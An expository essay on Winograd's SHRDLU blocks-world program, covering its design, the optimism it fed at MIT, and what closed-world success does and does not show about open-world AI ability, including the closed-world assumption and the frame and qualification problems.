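# From SHRDLU's blocks world to the open world: what success in a closed test shows about general AI capability

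## What SHRDLU was and how it worked

SHRDLU was an early computer program for understanding English. Terry Winograd wrote it between 1968 and 1970 as a doctoral student at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). A person typed commands, questions and statements at a terminal, and the program typed replies and moved toy blocks in a scene on a screen. The name comes from ETAOIN SHRDLU, the order of the letter keys on a Linotype typesetting machine.

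SHRDLU's world consisted of eight toys, a box, a table and a hand, and Winograd had supplied every fact about them. The conversations he published were fluent, and many people saw the program as a step towards machines that understand language in general. How much does success in such a world show about ability outside it?

The same question arises about current AI systems, which people judge largely by benchmarks, demonstrations and red-teaming. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which lets people compare systems. In a demonstration, people show a system working on cases they have chosen. Red-teaming is deliberately trying to make a system fail, misbehave or reveal a dangerous ability. Much of this testing concerns frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. In all three, people observe what a system does under some conditions and infer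 what it would do under others. SHRDLU is a useful first case because it is small enough to examine in detail and see how much of its success came from the program and how much from the world it worked in.

### The scene and the machine

Winograd's doctoral thesis, published as *Procedures as a Representation for Data in a Computer Program* (1971), describes a simple robot with one arm and an eye, which existed only as a drawing on the screen. At the start of the sample conversation, its table held five blocks and three pyramids, coloured red, green or blue, and a white box with one of the pyramids inside. Each object's position was given by three coordinates, each between 0 and 1200. Objects could not rotate, and each rested on exactly one other thing, so the model could not represent even a simple bridge standing on two supports. The hand picked up an object by moving over its centre and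 switching on an imaginary magnet. Everything the robot did was a combination of moving the hand, grasping and letting go.

Winograd calls the model of the blocks "very simple" and explains that he built it less to simulate a robot than to provide "a world to talk about", one in which a person could say many different kinds of things. He restricted the world as a research strategy, because a program could be given thorough knowledge of a table of toys but not all the knowledge that people bring to a conversation.

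SHRDLU ran on a PDP-10, a large time-shared computer, and took between 5 and 20 seconds to process a sentence. The thesis gives a vocabulary of 200 words and about 80K of memory in total. The dictionary stored only root forms and a separate routine handled endings, so the program could also handle forms such as "littlest" that had no entry. Short accounts tend to understate the program's size. The figure of fifty words that sometimes appears is an encyclopedia's estimate of how few words would be enough to describe the objects and places in the scene.

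The K stands for thousands of PDP-10 machine words of 36 bits each, so 80K is roughly 360 kilobytes. By Winograd's breakdown, the interpreters for the programming languages took about 25,000 machine words, the grammar and the general rules of meaning 22,500, the dictionary and the knowledge about blocks 16,500, and the data for the particular scene 2,500. A conversation like the published one needed about 12,000 more as working space. *A Procedural Model of Language Understanding*, a 1973 chapter by Winograd, gives the total as about 100K.

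### The parts and what passes between them

The thesis divides the program into a dozen named parts. One routine first looks up each word of a typed sentence in the dictionary, stripping endings where necessary, and then passes the words and their definitions to the grammar.

The grammar is a set of programs, one for each main type of English unit: the clause, the noun group (such as "a big red block"), the verb group, the preposition group and so on. Each program examines the next words in the sentence and tries to build a unit of its type, calling the other programs to build the parts. Winograd based the grammar on the linguist M. A. K. Halliday's systemic grammar, which describes a sentence by the choices that carry its meaning, such as question or command, active or passive, singular or plural. The programs label each unit with these features, so later stages can use the labels without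 re-examining the word order.

About a dozen semantic programs then turn the units into something the computer can act on. For "a red cube which supports a pyramid" they produce instructions for a search. In ordinary logical notation, the search looks for objects *x* and *y* such that

> block(*x*), red(*x*), equal-sided(*x*), pyramid(*y*), supports(*x*, *y*).

The word "cube" has disappeared because the dictionary defines a cube as a block with equal sides. The semantic programs also use a rough classification of things into animate and inanimate, physical objects and properties, and so on, to rule out some combinations immediately. When asked whether the table can pick up blocks, the program answers no without examining any blocks, because picking up requires an animate subject.

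For the search, Winograd used a cut-down version of PLANNER, a deduction system that Carl Hewitt designed at MIT. Given a goal, PLANNER looks for a matching fact in its database. If it finds none, it runs a procedure that might establish the goal. These procedures are called "theorems", although many of them are closer to recipes. When a choice leads to a dead end, PLANNER goes back to the last point where it had an alternative and tries that.

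The theorems about the toy world form a collection called BLOCKS. If the goal is to grasp block B1 while the hand is holding another object, B2, the grasping theorem first checks that the hand can lift B1. It then finds that the hand is full and sets up a new goal, to get rid of B2. This is usually done by putting B2 on the table, which requires one theorem to find a large enough empty space and another to work out where the hand must go. With the hand empty, the grasping theorem checks whether anything is standing on B1. If so, that object must be grasped and removed too, so the theorem calls itself. The program plans the whole sequence before anything moves on the screen. If B2 turns out to be in the way later in the plan, PLANNER can go back and choose another place for it.

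The last part is the data on the current scene, a list of short statements such as "B1 is a block," "B1 is red" and "B1 supports B2." Whenever an object moves, BLOCKS theorems erase the statements that have become false and add the new ones. A display routine draws the picture from this list, and an answering routine composes the English reply.

SHRDLU's semantic programs start before the grammar has finished parsing a sentence. As soon as the grammar has a plausible noun group, it calls a semantic program, which may call PLANNER to consult the data. The result goes back to the grammar in time to change how it parses the rest of the sentence. Winograd regarded this interaction between the parts as what made the system possible.

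### One sentence, step by step

Late in the sample conversation, the person types "put the blue pyramid on the block in the box". The sentence has two possible structures, and grammar alone cannot show which one the person means. Either the blue pyramid is on a block and should go into the box, or it should go onto a block that is already in the box.

The program proceeds as follows.

1. The grammar recognises "put" as a command and looks for a noun group to serve as its object. It collects "the blue pyramid", sees that a preposition follows, and extends the group to "the blue pyramid on the block".
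2. The group begins with "the", which normally means that the speaker has a particular object in mind. A semantic program therefore translates the description into a search, and PLANNER looks for every object that is a pyramid, is blue and is on a block.
3. The search finds nothing. The scene contains one blue pyramid, and it is not on a block.
4. The semantic program reports failure and the grammar backs up. It now tries the shorter group "the blue pyramid", for which the search finds exactly one object.
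5. The remaining words, "on the block in the box", form a single phrase naming a destination. An earlier command had put a blue block in the box, so this description also picks out a real object.
6. The finished command becomes a goal for PLANNER, the BLOCKS theorems work out the movements, and the program prints "OK".

The grammar stops at the first reading that passes its checks rather than listing every possible one. If the blue pyramid had been on a block at the time, the longer noun group would have passed at step 3, and SHRDLU would have responded to the same words by putting the pyramid in the box.

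In step 3, PLANNER finds no record of a blue pyramid on a block, and the program concludes that there is no such pyramid. This inference is sound because SHRDLU's records are complete. If they were incomplete, an object could exist without being recorded. Winograd assumed that the robot's eye had supplied the shape, size, colour and location of every object before the conversation began. After that, only the robot's hand could move anything, and every movement updated the records. The picture on the screen came from the same data, so there was no separate scene that the records could get wrong. A world like this, whose contents are all fixed and known in advance, is called a closed world.

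If the same grammar and deduction system controlled a real robot with a camera, there could be a second blue pyramid on a block behind the box, where the camera could not see it. The search at step 3 would come back empty, as before. The grammar would then discard the reading the speaker intended and settle on the other one, and the robot would move the wrong pyramid and report success.

The program relies on the same assumption to handle words like "every" and "no". To establish that a block supports every pyramid, PLANNER looks for a pyramid that the block does not support and takes the failure to find one as proof. Winograd remarks that for the robot, "every" means "every one I know about". He describes this as a convenience that a later version would have to change, not as a requirement of PLANNER.

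### The range of the conversation

The 1973 chapter prints a conversation of 44 inputs, which Winograd had worked through line by line in preparation, with a commentary on how the program handled them. Much of the conversation involves words that have no fixed reference. The second input is "grasp the pyramid", and because there are three pyramids, the program replies that it does not understand which one the person means. Three inputs later, the person asks what "the pyramid" is supported by, and the program answers that it is the box. It can answer this time because it has since mentioned one particular pyramid, and it keeps a record of when each object last came up. When "it" could refer to either of two things, the program sometimes prints its choice so that the person can object.

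Some of SHRDLU's pronoun rules did more than pick the most recently mentioned object. If a person asked whether there was a green block on a table and then "what color is it?", the program took "it" to mean the table, on the principle that people don't ask for information they have just given. Winograd acknowledges that such rules cover little of the problem, and gives the example "I dropped a bottle of Coke on the table and it broke". A listener would take "it" to mean the table if the speaker had just asked for the tool box, but the bottle if the speaker had just asked for furniture polish. This inference depends on knowing what tool boxes and polish are for, and SHRDLU had no knowledge of that kind.

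The questions about reasons are probably the most striking part. The person asks when the robot picked up the green pyramid, and then asks some form of "why?" five times. The robot answers that it wanted to get rid of the pyramid, to clean off the red cube, to put that cube on a large green one, to build a stack, and finally "because you asked me to". The program derives these replies from records it makes while carrying out a command. It stores its larger goals as events, each with a starting time, a finishing time and a pointer to the goal it served. To answer "why", the program moves one step up this chain, which ends at a special marker for a request from the user. To answer "how", it moves down to the steps that achieved the goal. The explanations therefore accurately report the program's planning, within the narrow range of things it planned.

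The event memory is also complete, like the scene data. After the person names the largest block "superblock" and asks why the robot dropped it, the program replies that it cannot explain an event that did not happen. SHRDLU has no record of dropping any block, so it treats the event as one that never occurred. When the person asserts that there were five blocks to the left of the box earlier, the program corrects the number to four. But when the person says that they own the blue pyramid and all blocks that are not red, the program accepts this and reasons from it, because its data held nothing about ownership beforehand.

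SHRDLU's complete record of the scene could not settle every question about what was possible. Asked whether a pyramid can be supported by a block, it answered yes, because PLANNER found an example in the scene. Asked whether a pyramid can support a pyramid, it answered "I don't know." The scene contained no example, but here the program did not treat that as proof that it could never happen. The answer was in a sense available, since the BLOCKS programs determined what the robot could stack, but SHRDLU could not examine its own programs. When the next input told it to stack up two pyramids, it tried, failed and printed "I can't".

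The program could also add words to its vocabulary. The person begins a question with "does a steeple", and the program interrupts to report that "steeple" is not in its vocabulary. The person defines it as "a stack which contains two green cubes and a pyramid". The program then answers no when asked whether there are any steeples, and when told to build one, it clears a green cube and builds it. The program could use a single definition both to recognise steeples and to build them because it stored meanings as procedures. This also depended on the definition using only words and actions that the program already had.

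### What was new

Winograd compares SHRDLU with many earlier language programs, including ELIZA and STUDENT. ELIZA, which Joseph Weizenbaum described in 1966, imitated a psychotherapist by rearranging the user's words into a question or reacting to a keyword. Any sentence containing "mother" might get the reply "Tell me more about your family". STUDENT, which Daniel Bobrow wrote in 1964, solved algebra problems stated in English by reading each sentence as an equation. Winograd grants that such programs got impressive results but objects that they ignored anything in a sentence that did not fit their special format.

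SHRDLU, by comparison, analysed the full structure of a sentence, connected the words to particular objects, acted on those objects, and remembered what it had done and why. ELIZA could keep up a conversation about anything because it had no model of any subject, so its replies could not be right or wrong. SHRDLU's replies were about objects shown on a screen, so a person could check them.

SHRDLU's parts were less original than their combination. The deduction system was Hewitt's design and the theory of grammar was largely Halliday's. William Woods had already designed a system that expressed questions about airline flights in a formal query language, though he assumed that there would be subroutines to work out the answers. Winograd acknowledges that other programs had made limited use of meaning to guide the analysis of a sentence. SHRDLU, which one person built in less than two years,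 used meaning at every level of the analysis, in a single working program that handled commands, questions and statements in a connected conversation.

SHRDLU's grammar was written for English in general, not only for sentences about blocks, though Winograd warns that it was far from complete and could not yet handle numerous sentences even about blocks. An appendix to the thesis prints the grammar's analysis of a long hypothetical question about how many eggs would have gone into a cake if a mother's recipe had not turned out to be wrong. The grammar parses the nested clauses and awkward tenses correctly. But BLOCKS contained nothing about eggs or recipes, so SHRDLU had no database in which to look up "the cake" and no theorem that could have led to an answer.

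## What was claimed for SHRDLU, and what followed

According to a common story, SHRDLU's success made AI researchers overconfident, and their confidence collapsed when they tried to build similar programs for less tidy subjects. Wikipedia's article on SHRDLU gives this account, marked "citation needed". Documents from the time show what Winograd claimed, what his laboratory promised its funder, and which forecasts were circulating before the program existed.

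### Winograd's own claims

Winograd begins his thesis by imagining a future in which people talk to a computer as they would to a research assistant, a librarian or a secretary. He explains that the toy robot was only a test area, that "the language programs do not depend on any special subject matter", and that people had already adapted them to other uses. Near the end he writes that "it should be similarly easy to define new worlds of discourse" with the tools he had used for the blocks. Anyone who read only these passages could reasonably have concluded that the hard part was done and that each new subject needed only its own version of the BLOCKS theorems.

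The closing chapter is less encouraging about extending the program. Winograd sorts the knowledge in a language program by how difficult it is to change. Passing facts, such as the departure time of a flight, are the easiest, and SHRDLU could pick them up in conversation. Individual words are also fairly easy. One line of code was enough to mark "cat" as a noun, "purple" as an adjective and "walk" as a verb for the grammar. The grammar itself and the basic categories the program uses to divide up its world are much harder to change, because many other parts depend on them. People build up this sort of knowledge over years and seldom revise it.

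Winograd admits that how easily SHRDLU learned "steeple" is a little deceptive. He gives the counterexample of "face", as in the face of a block. To use the word, the program would need the idea of a part of an object that is not itself an object. SHRDLU lacked this idea, and a definition typed in English could not supply it, because the change might affect every relation in the model that involved parts. A programmer would have to rework the categories by hand. The faces of the blocks were visible on the screen, so even a complete model of this small scene left out things that a person looking at it would mention.

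Winograd calls the project "a small step" and writes that the program's knowledge covers only a tiny, simplified subject. Someone had to program most of that knowledge rather than tell it to SHRDLU. Widening it would take "much more than building bigger memories or more efficient lookup methods", because the program would need a way to organise many kinds of knowledge and apply the right piece. He gives a pair of sentences in which someone puts either a heavy book or a butterfly wing on a table "and it broke". People know at once that the table broke in the first and the wing in the second. SHRDLU could make such a choice only when the answer depended on a simple fact already in its data.

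The confident and modest passages are compatible. A programmer who chose the categories in advance could perhaps write a second small world as easily as the first, and the grammar would work in both. But Winograd had no comparable method for enlarging a world whose categories proved too few. Even the claim about new worlds was a prediction, because the thesis does not work out a second one in the same detail.

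In his 1973 chapter, Winograd was more specific about what SHRDLU lacked. One weakness was how it coordinated its parts. People who hear only "skid, crash, hospital" picture what happened, although the words have no grammatical connection. They use grammar or meaning, whichever helps more at the moment, while SHRDLU kept to a fixed hierarchy of control.

SHRDLU's other weakness was that it did not treat language as communication between two intelligent people. In Winograd's example, a speaker mentions dropping a Coke bottle on a table, and the listener works out whether the table or the bottle broke from whether the speaker then asks for the tool box or the furniture polish. The listener has to know what tools and polish are for and that a broken bottle spills its contents, and has to assume that the accident explains the request. A speaker who asks for polish could have broken the table,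 repaired it and now want to hide the marks, but would then have mentioned the repair. The example depends on facts about tools, drinks, furniture and what people bother to say, and it is hard to see how anyone could have listed them in advance as the contents of one small world.

### What the laboratory promised

Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert, who led the AI laboratory at MIT, had greater ambitions for SHRDLU. Papert had supervised the thesis. The laboratory got most of its money from ARPA, the US Defense Department's research agency, and described hopes for SHRDLU in its proposals to the agency.

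Minsky and Papert's October 1971 *Proposal to ARPA for Research on Artificial Intelligence at M.I.T., 1971–1972* presented SHRDLU as the first major example of a new style of programming that had spread "almost explosively" through the laboratory. They hoped it would end the stereotype of the computer as a fast but stupid slave. Their example was clearing a block before stacking another on it, a step that a programmer would normally have to write into every plan. Winograd had instead written the knowledge about support and free space once, and SHRDLU used it whenever a goal required it. Minsky and Papert wanted to keep such knowledge permanently in the system, so that any program written there would handle stacking sensibly.

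They were also frank about the difficulties. Adding bridges and arches would mean changing the data and the theorems about building at the same time, because both assumed that each object had a single support. They wrote that they did "not really know, yet" how hard this would be. Even a new relation such as "next to" would require new procedures, changes to the old theorems so that they called those procedures at the right moments, and revised meanings for several words.

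The alternative was to leave the blocks world as it was and build another "micro-world" beside it. Minsky and Papert used this term for a deliberately simplified domain in which programmers supply all the knowledge a program needs. A second micro-world might cover what structures are for, with boxes for storage and towers for height, and a set of rules would connect it to the first. They expected that this would not be excessively hard, but nobody had done it. In their proposal, they also warned that an apparently successful experiment had led to decline at other laboratories, because people had not understood the principles behind the performance and so had not seen its limits.

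Minsky and Papert (1973) made bolder claims in June 1973. Their *Proposal to ARPA for Continued Research on A.I. for 1973* called SHRDLU the latest clear breakthrough in understanding English and listed milestones. They would not predict a date for each, but they "would be surprised if any of them took as much as three years". In the main one, a person would tell a computer with eyes and hands that a circuit board had a defective diode, probably the third in the row on the left, and the machine would check it and replace it if necessary. The machine would have no diagram of the board or special markings to guide it, and the person could use any English that a human technician would accept. Other milestones were a robot that could make a cup of instant coffee and a version of SHRDLU that people could extend by describing the extensions in English.

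Minsky and Papert also believed that intelligence had fewer subsystems than an Apollo moon mission, and that the topics the laboratory had already considered were a significant fraction of what was needed for machine intelligence.

The best evidence for the common story is that two of the most influential people in the field endorsed a three-year limit for getting from toy blocks to real electronics, with SHRDLU as their main evidence on language. By the summer of 1976 the laboratory had no machine that could repair an unfamiliar circuit board on request, and nobody could extend SHRDLU just by talking to it.

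The proposal was a request for funding, however, which gave Minsky and Papert a reason to sound confident. Some of their confidence also came from robotics, where the laboratory's vision system had looked at a structure of real blocks, taken it apart and rebuilt it in mirror image. Other groups had begun connecting SHRDLU to programs with practical purposes, which supports Winograd's remark about other uses, but Minsky and Papert were careful to note that none of these went beyond what SHRDLU could already do.

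### Older forecasts and the Lighthill report

AI researchers were making large predictions before Winograd started work on SHRDLU. In 1957 Herbert Simon, one of the founders of the field, predicted that within ten years a computer would be world chess champion and prove an important new mathematical theorem. In 1965 he wrote that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man can do.

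The forecast most often connected with this period appeared in *Life* magazine on 20 November 1970. The journalist Brad Darrach quoted Minsky as saying that a machine would have the general intelligence of an average human being in three to eight years. Minsky later said that the magazine had misquoted him. Winograd had submitted his thesis on SHRDLU that August, so it could have influenced the forecast, but the article was mainly about Shakey, a mobile robot at the Stanford Research Institute. The disputed quotation is therefore weak evidence of SHRDLU's effect. The 1973 proposal is better evidence of Minsky's views, and it sets deadlines for particular tasks but gives no date for human-level intelligence.

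In Britain, the head of the Science Research Council, which funded most university research, asked the hydrodynamicist James Lighthill for an independent view of AI. In *Artificial Intelligence*, Lighthill set out to describe how the field looked to a lay person after two months of reading and talking with people who worked in it. His general conclusion, quoted in the encyclopedia article *Lighthill report*, was that no part of the field had "produced the major impact that was then promised". According to the same article, the report gave the British government the basis for ending its support for AI research at most universities.

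Lighthill was referring to the promises of people who entered the field around 1950 and 1960. He blamed much of the disappointment on what he called the combinatorial explosion. The number of possibilities a program must consider grows so fast with the size of the problem that a method that works on a small example becomes useless on a large one. This is a reason to doubt any result from a small domain, including SHRDLU's. But the failed hopes he described were a decade or two older than SHRDLU, so his report does not show that SHRDLU raised them.

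The Council published Lighthill's survey with four replies as the *Lighthill Report* (Lighthill, Sutherland and colleagues, 1973). The psychologist Stuart Sutherland defended the basic research in AI that Lighthill thought least worth supporting. Replies also came from the computer scientist Roger Needham and from Donald Michie, whose robotics group at Edinburgh had much to lose. Christopher Longuet-Higgins argued that the field was valuable mainly for what it could contribute to theories of the human mind, for which he used the new name "cognitive science". On this view, a program like SHRDLU could be valuable as a precise theory of how people use language, even if nobody ever extended it to a practical subject.

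### Attempts to go further

In March 1974, Winograd surveyed the field for an audience in Tokyo in *Five Lectures on Artificial Intelligence*. He described existing programs as brittle because they failed completely if a user mistyped one word or the program lacked one fact. Most researchers had stopped building complete conversational programs and were working on separate components. Even so, Winograd expected large systems with significantly better performance within a few years.

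Eugene Charniak, who had helped implement the version of PLANNER that SHRDLU used, worked on children's stories, which use simple words but rely on much that children already know. In one story, Jack is painting a picture of a red airplane, and Janet, who wants his paints, tells him that the paints make the picture look funny. Minsky and Papert reported in 1971 that Charniak's program could explain that she said this because she wanted the paints. To do this, the program had to treat "funny" as a criticism, transfer the criticism from the picture to the paints, and know that people sometimes criticize what they want to get. The program required the story in a special format rather than ordinary English.

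Charniak handled such connections with "demons", small procedures that run when a particular kind of event occurs. When a girl in a story shakes her piggy bank, the program activates a demon that checks for any mention of money, so that if she later has a nickel, the program can work out where it came from. Winograd pointed out that a story of any length activates many demons at once, and that they interfere with one another.

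The rules were also difficult to get right. In another of Charniak's examples, Janet plans to buy Jack a top for his birthday. Penny tells her not to, because Jack already has one and "will make you take it back". To work out that "it" means the new top, Charniak first proposed a rule to watch for a present's return to the shop if someone might not like it. He then wrote a version of the story in which Penny says only that Jack will make Janet take the top back. Readers still understand that Jack would not want it, but the rule fails because nothing earlier in the story suggests that he might dislike the present. Minsky and Papert quote his conclusion that he could produce many such variations, all depending on the same knowledge but not covered by the rule as he had written it. In 1973 he was still looking for a correct version of the rule that would cover every case.

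Drew McDermott, a student at the same laboratory, worked on what a program should believe when its information is incomplete, a problem that SHRDLU never faced. If his program was told that Fred is a bird and that Fred cannot fly, it would look for a fact to reconcile the two, such as that Fred is a penguin. It might then infer that Fred lives in Antarctica. If it was later told that Fred lives in Sydney, it would have to assume that Fred lives in a zoo there or drop the conclusion that he is a penguin, along with anything inferred from it. Minsky and Papert hoped that a later version could be attached to SHRDLU's language programs. The existing version took its input in a logical notation and relied on carefully tuned procedures for a few topics, such as where things are and where creatures are going.

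By the middle of the decade, the MIT group had concluded that the main problem in AI was how to represent large amounts of knowledge in a usable form. In *Artificial Intelligence, Language, and the Study of Knowledge*, Goldstein and Papert describe this as a change of strategy across the field. Early researchers had hoped to find a few powerful methods of reasoning that would work on any subject, but such methods had proved hopelessly inefficient when a program had a lot of knowledge to search through. Goldstein and Papert call SHRDLU a tour de force, but they place it in AI's "romantic" period, when researchers tended to promote one approach after another as a complete theory of intelligence. In SHRDLU's case, the approach was to write knowledge as procedures.

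Goldstein and Papert's own proposal built on Minsky's idea of "frames", packets of knowledge about typical things and situations. A frame for tickling, for example, would include the fact that people often tickle with feathers. A program could then link the nose in "John tickled the girl with the funny nose" to the girl rather than treat it as John's instrument. But people also understand sentences about tickling with objects that nobody has listed as suitable. The questions Goldstein and Papert leave open include how a program could do that and how it would acquire all its frames.

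Winograd worked on the same problem. He sketched a new way of representing knowledge in one of his Tokyo lectures, and he and Daniel Bobrow, who had written STUDENT, developed their ideas into a programming language called KRL (Knowledge Representation Language) at Xerox's research centre in Palo Alto. They published an overview in 1977. They intended KRL to be the foundation for a new generation of programs that understood language. When they tried a first version on a series of small programs, they found much that needed redesigning. They never built the full language-understanding system they had designed it for.

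### Winograd's change of view

Until the late 1970s Winograd treated these setbacks as engineering problems. He then came to think that the aim itself was mistaken, largely through conversations with Fernando Flores, a former minister in Salvador Allende's government in Chile who came to Stanford after his release from prison. In a 1983 interview with Le Monde, *The Homo Sapiens and the Thinking Robot*, Winograd explained that his background in mathematics and computing had led him to see language as a formal system, while Flores, with his experience of politics, saw it as a form of action. A person who says "I will come tomorrow" makes a promise, which changes the situation between speaker and listener. Winograd argued that a computer cannot make such a promise because it is not a member of society.

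Winograd now believed that a computer has no more ideas than a book does and will never be able to handle every unforeseen situation. Its designers decide in advance what kinds of things it can learn, even if they do not decide the details. The word "face" had been an example of this in 1971, but he thought then that later researchers could write programs to learn such words.

John McCarthy, a founder of AI who was also at Stanford, circulated a translation of the interview with his own comments. He concluded that Winograd no longer seemed to believe in AI. He answered the point about unforeseen situations by arguing that designers do not have to foresee each situation in detail, as long as they foresee situations in sufficient generality. Another colleague complained that philosophy was no substitute for experimental results. In 1983 neither side had a program that could settle the disagreement.

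In *Understanding Computers and Cognition* (1986), Winograd and Flores argued that a program can deal only with the objects, properties and operations that its designers have chosen to represent, and that human understanding depends on a background of shared practices that nobody can write down completely. They recommended designing computers as tools that help people communicate and coordinate their work, rather than as machines that understand people. Winograd's later career went in this direction. The oral history *Terry Winograd* (2023) covers his move into the study of how people interact with computers and mentions two of the students he advised, the founders of Google.

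Charniak's difficulties and those of KRL show that researchers in the 1970s could not write down enough everyday knowledge by hand, or organise it well enough, to move beyond small worlds. They do not prove the stronger thesis of the 1986 book, because they leave open whether a program could acquire such knowledge in some other way.

The common story is therefore about half right. SHRDLU encouraged excessive optimism at MIT, where Minsky and Papert, who headed the laboratory, relied on it when they promised results that were not achieved. But the optimism was older than the program, and Winograd himself gave some of the clearest warnings in the thesis that announced it. No one in these documents argued directly from success with the blocks to human-level intelligence. Minsky and Papert's mistake in 1973 was about a much smaller step, from handling toy blocks on a table to working on circuit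 boards.

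## What makes a world closed or open

Toy blocks on a table and a circuit board on a workbench differ in how much a designer can specify in advance. The two settings may have looked alike when Minsky and Papert hoped to get from one to the other within three years, since both contain simple parts in a small space. Winograd could write down everything about his table that would ever matter to the program, but nobody could do that for a workbench with an unfamiliar board, where the faulty part might be scorched, hidden under a wire or soldered in backwards.

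In a closed world, the objects, actions, words and success conditions are fixed and known in advance. In an open world, the system may encounter relevant things that neither it nor its designers listed beforehand. A setting can be closed in some respects and open in others.

### Six conditions

The designer of a closed world can list every object in it and every property that matters. Winograd allowed three shapes (round, pointed and rectangular) and five colours. SHRDLU never had to detect an object it had missed or infer the shape of one that was partly hidden.

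The actions are fixed too, and their effects are known. The hand's three actions were the only events that could happen in SHRDLU's world, and a grasp never slipped. So the program didn't need to check that the blocks had ended up where it planned to put them.

SHRDLU's vocabulary grew only when a person added a word, such as "steeple". SHRDLU therefore never had to guess a word's meaning from context, as people do when they read about an unfamiliar subject.

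SHRDLU's input was already in symbols. People typed their sentences, because Winograd had not attempted speech, and the scene came as a list of statements. A camera delivers only a grid of brightness values, so a separate program must work out which objects are present. That program will sometimes be wrong, and everything that depends on it has to allow for its mistakes.

A closed world also has a known test of success. A command to put one block on another has succeeded when the data record the first block as being on the second, so SHRDLU could check its own plans and try again if one failed. Success was harder to test in the conversation, because only the person at the keyboard knew which block "it" meant, and nothing in the data could show that SHRDLU had chosen the wrong one.

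Finally, no other agent acted in SHRDLU's world, so the program never had to watch for changes it had not made or adapt to someone who changed tactics in response to it. This restriction was common at the time. *Some New Directions in Robot Problem Solving* (Fikes, Hart and Nilsson, 1972) described the previous several years of research as centred on single robots pursuing single goals in static environments, and discussed how to relax those limits.

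### The closed-world assumption

When SHRDLU searched for a blue pyramid on a block and found none, it concluded that there was no such pyramid. Reiter (1977), in *On Closed World Data Bases*, gave this kind of reasoning a name, the closed-world assumption, and a definition. For any simple positive statement *P* about named objects, such as "A is on B",

> if *P* does not follow from the database, assume that *P* is false.

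In Reiter's example, if an airline's records contain no entry for Air Canada flight 103 from Vancouver to Toulouse, a clerk concludes that the flight does not go there.

The assumption saves a great deal of storage. Ten blocks give 90 possible statements of the form "*x* is directly on *y*". At most nine of these can be true at once, since each block rests on only one thing and at least one must be on the table. A program that makes the assumption stores only the true statements. Without it, the program would also have to store at least 81 statements about which blocks are not on which.

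Reiter warns that the closed-world assumption, which treats any statement that can't be proved as false, presumes total knowledge of the subject. It can also produce a contradiction. Suppose a database records that block A or block B is in the box, but not which one. The program can't prove that A is in the box, so it assumes that A is not. It assumes the same about B, and the two assumptions together contradict the record. Reiter showed that this cannot happen if the database contains only definite facts and rules that derive one definite fact from others.

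Reiter (1981), in *Towards a Logical Reconstruction of Database Theory*, separated the closed-world assumption from two others that usually accompany it. One is that no individuals exist except those in the database, and the other is that different names refer to different individuals. SHRDLU needed all three to answer even a simple question. When asked how many blocks were not in the box, it answered four. That is correct only if there are no unrecorded blocks, no block has two names, and every block not recorded as being in the box is outside it.

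A program can apply the closed-world assumption, which treats anything not recorded as false, in any setting. The assumption gives correct answers in a closed world because the records are complete. An airline's timetable is complete because the airline decides which flights exist, much as Winograd's data determined which blocks existed in his scene. A hospital's records can be incomplete. If a patient's file does not mention a penicillin allergy, the patient may have no allergy or may never have taken penicillin, and treating the two cases alike could be fatal.

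### The frame and qualification problems

A program that acts needs more than a complete record of the present, because its actions change the world. Suppose block C is red and a robot moves block A onto block B. It is obvious to a person that C is still red, but this does not follow logically from a rule that states only where A ends up. John McCarthy and Patrick Hayes described this difficulty in 1969, and it became known as the frame problem.

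One remedy is to add rules about what does not change, such as "if C is red before A moves, C is red afterwards". Most actions leave most properties alone, so a world with *M* actions and *N* properties needs almost *M* × *N* such rules, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Frame Problem*. Ten actions and fifty properties would need nearly 500. The rules also make reasoning slow. Winograd noted that a program using them might have to trace a long chain of deductions back through time to prove that a block nobody had touched was still in its place.

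SHRDLU avoided the problem by correcting its data about the moved block and leaving nearly everything else unchanged. A few other procedures updated facts that depended on position, such as which blocks had clear tops. This worked because Winograd knew every property a move could affect.

The encyclopedia's open-world example is a robot that takes a teacup from a cupboard. This changes the cup's position but not the teapot's, and if a spoon was resting in the cup, the spoon moves too. Similarly, the rule that moving an object doesn't change its colour usually holds, but it fails if someone moves the object into a pot of paint. Logicians now have workable ways of stating that things stay as they are unless there is evidence to the contrary, so the technical frame problem is more or less solved. This leaves the broader question of how a robot can tell what else might have changed when almost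 anything could be relevant.

Philosophers disagree about how serious this question is. Drew McDermott pointed out that people also fail to foresee the consequences of their actions, so a robot could be as intelligent as a person without foreseeing all of them. Jerry Fodor answered that a robot that considers only some consequences still needs a way to choose which ones. SHRDLU didn't need a way to choose because Winograd had made the choice when he decided what to represent.

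The qualification problem is the difficulty of listing every condition an action needs in order to work. McCarthy's *Circumscription* (1980) gives the example of crossing a river in a rowboat. The boat needs oars and rowlocks that are unbroken and fit each other, and someone can always think of another requirement. For blocks, McCarthy wrote a rule that a block ends up where the robot moves it unless something prevents the move. He listed three things that could prevent it: one of the objects is not a block, one has something on top of it, or the block to be moved is too heavy.

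A program can use such a rule by assuming that nothing prevents the move except what follows from the facts it has. McCarthy called this circumscription. The assumption is safe in a closed world. SHRDLU's procedures needed to check only a few conditions, such as whether the destination was occupied, because Winograd had put nothing else into the world that could stop the hand. In the open world the assumption can fail, because a real block might be glued to the table or a child might be holding it.

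McCarthy illustrates the difference with a puzzle in which three missionaries and three cannibals must cross a river in a boat that holds two. An uncooperative listener suggests walking to a bridge upstream and, when told there is no bridge, suggests a helicopter. When he is shown the intended solution, he objects that the boat might leak. By convention, nothing relevant exists in a puzzle beyond what it mentions or common sense implies. A person at a real river would treat that assumption as a guess and might well look for a bridge.

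### How large a closed world can be

A closed world can be large, though SHRDLU's was small. For example, a robot might be able to arrange *n* blocks with different names in any number of stacks. Here, arrangements differ only in which block is on which, not in where the stacks stand on the table.

To count the arrangements with exactly *k* stacks, first put all the blocks in a row, which can be done in *n*! ways (*n*! means *n* × (*n* − 1) × … × 1). Then cut the row into *k* pieces by choosing *k* − 1 of the *n* − 1 gaps between blocks. Each piece becomes a stack, with its leftmost block at the bottom. The order of the stacks does not matter, so this method counts every arrangement *k*! times, and the total must be divided by *k*!. Adding up the results for every possible number of stacks gives

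> Σ (from *k* = 1 to *n*) (*n*!/*k*!) · C(*n* − 1, *k* − 1),

where C(*n* − 1, *k* − 1) is the number of ways to choose the gaps. Three blocks have six arrangements in one stack, six in two stacks and one in three stacks, which makes 13. Ten blocks have 58,941,091.

A program that checked a million arrangements a second would take about a minute to go through the ten-block list. Twenty blocks have about 3.3 × 10²⁰ arrangements, which would take the same program roughly ten million years. The number grows this quickly even though every block, action and rule is known. Lighthill blamed such growth, known as the combinatorial explosion, for much of AI's disappointing progress.

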